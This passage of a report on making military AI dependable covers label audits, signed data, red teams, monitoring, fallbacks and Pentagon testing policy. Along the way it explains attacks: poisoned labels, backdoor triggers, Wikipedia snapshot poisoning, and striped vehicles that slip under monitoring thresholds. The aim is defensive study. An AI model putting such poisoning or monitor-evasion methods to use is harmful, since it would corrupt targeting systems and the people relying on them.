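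| Both | Monitoring in use | Sudden changes in the output | Rare errors |
| Both | Independent system or source | Errors that only one of the two makes | Errors that both make |
| Both | Incident reporting | The second case of the same error | The first case |
| Both | Fallback without the AI | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm once someone notices | Errors nobody has noticed |

### Checking labels, records and conditions

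In a label audit, people relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and engineers compare the two sets. Auditing 2,000 of the army's 200,000 photographs at a minute each would take about 33 hours. The 3,000 farm trucks that the contractor's staff marked as military would cause about 30 disagreements in that sample, all of the same kind, so the pattern would be hard to miss. But the auditors have to judge the vehicles for themselves instead of following the contractor's instructions.

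The 300 striped trucks that an enemy agent marked as civilian would cause only about three disagreements in the sample. If staff also mislabel 1% of vehicles by accident, the sample would contain about 20 of those mistakes, and the three could easily go unnoticed among them. Relabelling the whole collection would find all 300 trucks, but it would take one person about two years.

An expiry date stops a targeting tool from using a record that nobody has checked recently. For example, the tool could keep a site off the strike list until someone has compared its entry with a recent image. At ten minutes a site, checking the 1,000 targets of the first day of the war in Iran would have taken about 167 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 21 people. This rule would very probably have prevented the strike on the school in Minab. It does little against an intruder if the tool counts from the date of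 the last edit, because an entry the intruder falsified last night would then look like the most reliable one in the database.

A test under new conditions uses sensors, regions and seasons that the training pictures didn't cover. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual for its testers, calls for independent test data that share no examples with the training data and that developers never see, so they can't tune a model to the test. It also calls for data from unfamiliar conditions. Collecting the data takes the most effort, since somebody has to fly over the region again in winter, for example.

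Such tests are unlikely to find a backdoor. *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), from the National Academies' study of Air Force testing, calls it "intractable" to test against every possible trigger. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, each black or white, can take about 10³⁰ forms, and a trigger doesn't have to be a patch.

### Signatures, permissions and friendly attackers

A digital signature links a file's fingerprint to a person. Whoever approves the file uses a secret key to turn the fingerprint into a code. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the code came from that secret key and that the file hasn't changed since. The calculation takes very little time, so most of the work is in issuing keys, keeping them secret and replacing lost ones.

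*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, recommends that the original data be digitally signed and that anyone who changes the data sign the new version. It also advises compilers of public datasets to publish a fingerprint of every item, so that users can discard anything that has changed. This would stop an attacker who buys an expired web address listed in an image dataset and replaces the pictures there.

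As with a poisoned model, fingerprints don't help if the data were bad to begin with. Wikipedia, for example, releases copies of its pages twice a month at known times. An attacker can insert false text just before a page is copied, so that the text stays in the copy even after editors correct the live page. The NSA cites an industry analysis which found that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way, and suggests copying pages in a random order or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check the latest ones. An enemy agent on the labelling staff could also put a valid signature on wrong labels.

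Access control limits who can change what. An army might require two people to approve any change to a target record, so that a spy would need an accomplice or a careless colleague. The National Academies committee considers strong cybersecurity the first line of defence against probably most attacks on AI. But every extra permission required makes honest mistakes harder to correct. An analyst who notices that a barracks has become a school may not be allowed to edit the entry, and may write a note in another system instead.

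A red team is a friendly team that simulates an attack by trying to break in, poison the data or fool the model. The committee wants testers to use what these teams discover. Testers could also plant a backdoor in a copy of the model, trigger it, and check whether the monitoring software detects it. Red teams often find accidental weaknesses as well as planted ones. But they need scarce specialists, and if they fail to break in, a foreign intelligence service with ten years and a larger budget might still succeed.

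In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI. The team's planned attacks include data poisoning, physical patches and model theft. Measuring how often each attack works on real equipment would be especially useful, because the Dutch tests on military vehicles added their patches digitally.

### When the cause doesn't matter

Suppose a label audit finds three striped trucks marked as civilian. If the army recorded who labelled each picture, it can look up everything labelled by the same account and find the other 297. This search works equally well whether the labeller was a spy or a careless employee, and the army can remove the pictures without deciding which. The NSA recommends keeping such provenance records in a signed log that people can add to but not rewrite. The records are easy to create while staff are labelling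 pictures but may be impossible to reconstruct later, especially for public data.

A perfect record of where a picture came from doesn't show that its label is right. The NSA also wants suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of "known compromised data". A supplier could honestly sign that without ever having checked for poisoning.

Monitoring means comparing a system's inputs and outputs with what is normal. If a detector reports about 50 military trucks a day on one road, that number will typically vary by about seven by chance. An alarm set at three times that variation would go off below 29 or above 71. If an update to the camera's software pushed the count to 200, the army would know the same day. If the enemy hid ten of the 50 trucks from the detector by painting stripes on them, the count would fall to 40 and the alarm would not go off. A real offensive would also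 set off the alarm, so someone would have to investigate it when the army was busiest.

The NSA's rule for interpreting such alarms is that gradual changes suggest drift, its word for distribution shift, while abrupt and dramatic ones suggest an attack. This rule is more useful for deciding how quickly to investigate than for identifying the cause. One of the guidance's own examples of drift is a data source that switches from miles to kilometres, which can happen overnight, and an enemy can make changes slowly.

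In a guidebook on testing autonomous systems, the Department of Defense (2026) recommends run-time assurance, in which separate software watches a system while it works and can limit what it does. It also recommends continuous and adversarial testing.

An independent check compares the AI's answer with one from a different system or source. The NSA suggests combining several distinct models, because poisoned data may affect only some of them. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so a different kind of evidence is usually better than another model. A recent satellite image, for instance, would expose a false target record whether an accident or an attack caused it. The check requires a second system and someone with time to settle disagreements, which arose for 116 vehicles in 1,000 in the earlier example.

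Incident reporting spreads the news of one error to everyone who uses the same system. Aviation has done this well since 1976, when American pilots became able to report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and in many cases a report protects them from a penalty. An army would also have to get each report to the people who need it and include something they can act on. The Patriot office's 1991 warning about "very long run times" reached users but didn't specify how many hours was too long. Unlike airlines, armies also have to worry that an enemy who obtains the reports will have a list of their weaknesses. But keeping the reports secret can also keep the warning from an army's own crews.

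A fallback lets a unit keep working after it switches the AI off. It mainly requires practice, since an officer who hasn't planned a strike by hand for three years will be slow and make mistakes. The unit will also do much less. If 20 people using Maven can match more than 2,000 without it, the same 20 working by hand could handle about one target for every hundred they could handle with it. A commander who suspects a fault will therefore be reluctant to switch the AI off, so an army that wants the fallback to be used should decide beforehand how much evidence of a fault is enough.

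### Safeguards that get in each other's way

A safeguard against attacks can cause accidents. The NSA recommends removing statistically unusual data before training because some of them may be poisoned. It also recommends using training data that represent everything relevant and identifying edge cases that make models malfunction. If a filter discarded the most unusual 1% of 100,000 pictures, it could remove all 120 pictures of a rare missile launcher. The trained model could then fail to recognize the launcher, an error that an enemy might have tried to cause by poisoning the data.

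The guidance also advises diluting a small amount of poisoned data with clean data. That was reasonable in 2025, but Clarke and colleagues have since found cases where clean data made a backdoor stronger. An army that follows the advice should test the model again, as the NSA recommends whenever new data are added.

Frequent retraining is another compromise. It is the normal remedy for a new sensor or a new type of truck, but it gives an enemy more chances to poison the data and leaves less time to inspect them. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testers to confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's AI with new data. That helps when the enemy has changed its camouflage, but it is dangerous if the new data include scenes the enemy has spent the past month staging for the cameras.

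### What the rules require

Directive 3000.09 covers both accidents and attacks. It requires weapons to undergo realistic tests against enemies who adapt, repeated cyber tests, and further tests after changes. The services must also monitor whether a new environment calls for more testing. In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The testing rules still apply, but the waiver removes the review that would check whether testers had followed them.

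The directive leaves much to judgement. Scharre (2023) points out that the 2012 version required these measures to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 version requires only "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is weaker but more realistic, because no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never fail.

The June 2026 presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) argues that the update should address AI agents that plan and recommend actions, because it isn't clear where they fit under the current definitions.

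The 2024 testing manual covers weapons and other AI that the Pentagon buys, but it excludes generative AI until test methods for it mature. Neither document therefore covers a chatbot that summarises intelligence, the kind of system that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo in 2026.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is broader and applies to every defence project that includes AI. Staff must keep separate data for training, testing and independent verification, record where data came from, and monitor systems in use. They must also analyse security risks, including poisoned data. Where AI supports important or risky decisions, JSP 936 recommends but doesn't require additional checks of its output by an expert, though these might be the checks that matter most in a targeting cell.

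The UK Ministry of Defence describes the document as an "aiming point" because many of the tools it relies on are still in development. Projects that can't comply yet should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. The ministry also accepts that it may be possible to assure an AI system by arguing that it is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. This is a fair standard for average performance, but a detector could easily meet it while misidentifying every covered farm truck.

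The NSA guidance has less force. *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), an announcement by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, only encourages defence companies and the owners of national security systems to review the guidance. Congress went further in the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025. It ordered the Pentagon to write a security policy for its AI systems and security requirements for their suppliers, covering risks that include tampering and supply-chain attacks. These provisions should help mainly against attacks, and wouldn't make anyone update an old target record.

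### The pressure to go faster

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's operational testing office from 94 people to about 45. Hegseth wrote in a memo that a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office wrote the 2024 manual and, under Directive 3000.09, judges whether weapons on its oversight list have passed realistic tests. Those duties have grown with the use of AI, though some of the office's work may well have duplicated testing by the armed services.

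The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires the department to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. According to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, the strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements unless they are set in law. Officials give much the same reason for speed each time. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the new command as a response to an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technology. A spokesperson quoted in Vincent (2026), *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, contrasts a "slow-moving bureaucracy" with a "fast-moving threat".

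Kane and Chaudhry agree that many of the old barriers had to go, but they criticize the Pentagon for removing them without building enough capacity to evaluate what it adopts. In May 2026 it increased the number of approved suppliers of advanced models on its most secret networks from one to eight, without a matching increase in testers or lawyers. The June memorandum made the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars but made no office responsible for it and directed no money to it. The Pentagon also missed its own July deadline for demonstrating its main AI projects.

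The 30-day rule allows time for some testing. A team that checked 100 answers a day would have checked 3,000 by the deadline, and if all of them were right, the rule of three would put the failure rate on questions of that kind below about one in 1,000. But if each of the eight suppliers released four models a year, a new one would arrive about every 11 days, and the team would be testing about three at a time.

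Kane and Chaudhry cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Those models are now old, so the figures aren't a good guide to what the Pentagon uses today, but the wide range is still a reason to test a model on the task it will do. Kane and Chaudhry also argue that rushed evaluation is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has identified and then work around it. That may happen after a visible mistake, but if the mistakes are rare and fluently worded, operators may just as easily learn to trust the model too much.

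### Delay also costs lives

An army that waits for better tests keeps using its existing equipment, and people can die as a result. In February 2005, US Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested vehicles with better protection against roadside bombs. The Pentagon didn't make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and roadside bombs killed hundreds of American troops in the meantime. Researchers have since disputed how many lives the heaviest vehicles saved, but few people would defend the delay. The UK Ministry of Defence makes a similar case for using AI instead of soldiers for reconnaissance or to help with bomb disposal.

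The truck detector cut wrong labels from 100 to 20 per 1,000 vehicles, so if the army checks 1,000 vehicles a day, holding it back for six months would cause about 14,400 extra wrong labels. Using it at once would reduce the total but would mislabel about 1,620 more covered farm trucks in that time. If testers could find that fault in two weeks, the army should probably wait. If they would need six months and might still miss it, the army would do better to start using the detector in a limited role and have people check every truck before attacking it.

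The case for speed is stronger for a system that jams enemy drones than for one that lists buildings to bomb, because wrongly jamming a drone usually does less harm than wrongly bombing a building. The case is weaker for attacks than for accidents, because early use will reveal many accidental faults, but a backdoor may stay hidden through months of successful use until the enemy needs it.

Some safeguards don't delay a new system. An army can install a model within 30 days and still record provenance, report incidents, practise without the AI and check old records against new images. Kane and Chaudhry report 13,000 American strikes in 38 days of the war in Iran, or about 342 a day. Even if every strike had a separate target, spending ten minutes checking each target's record against a recent image would have taken about 57 hours of work a day, which seven or eight people could do.
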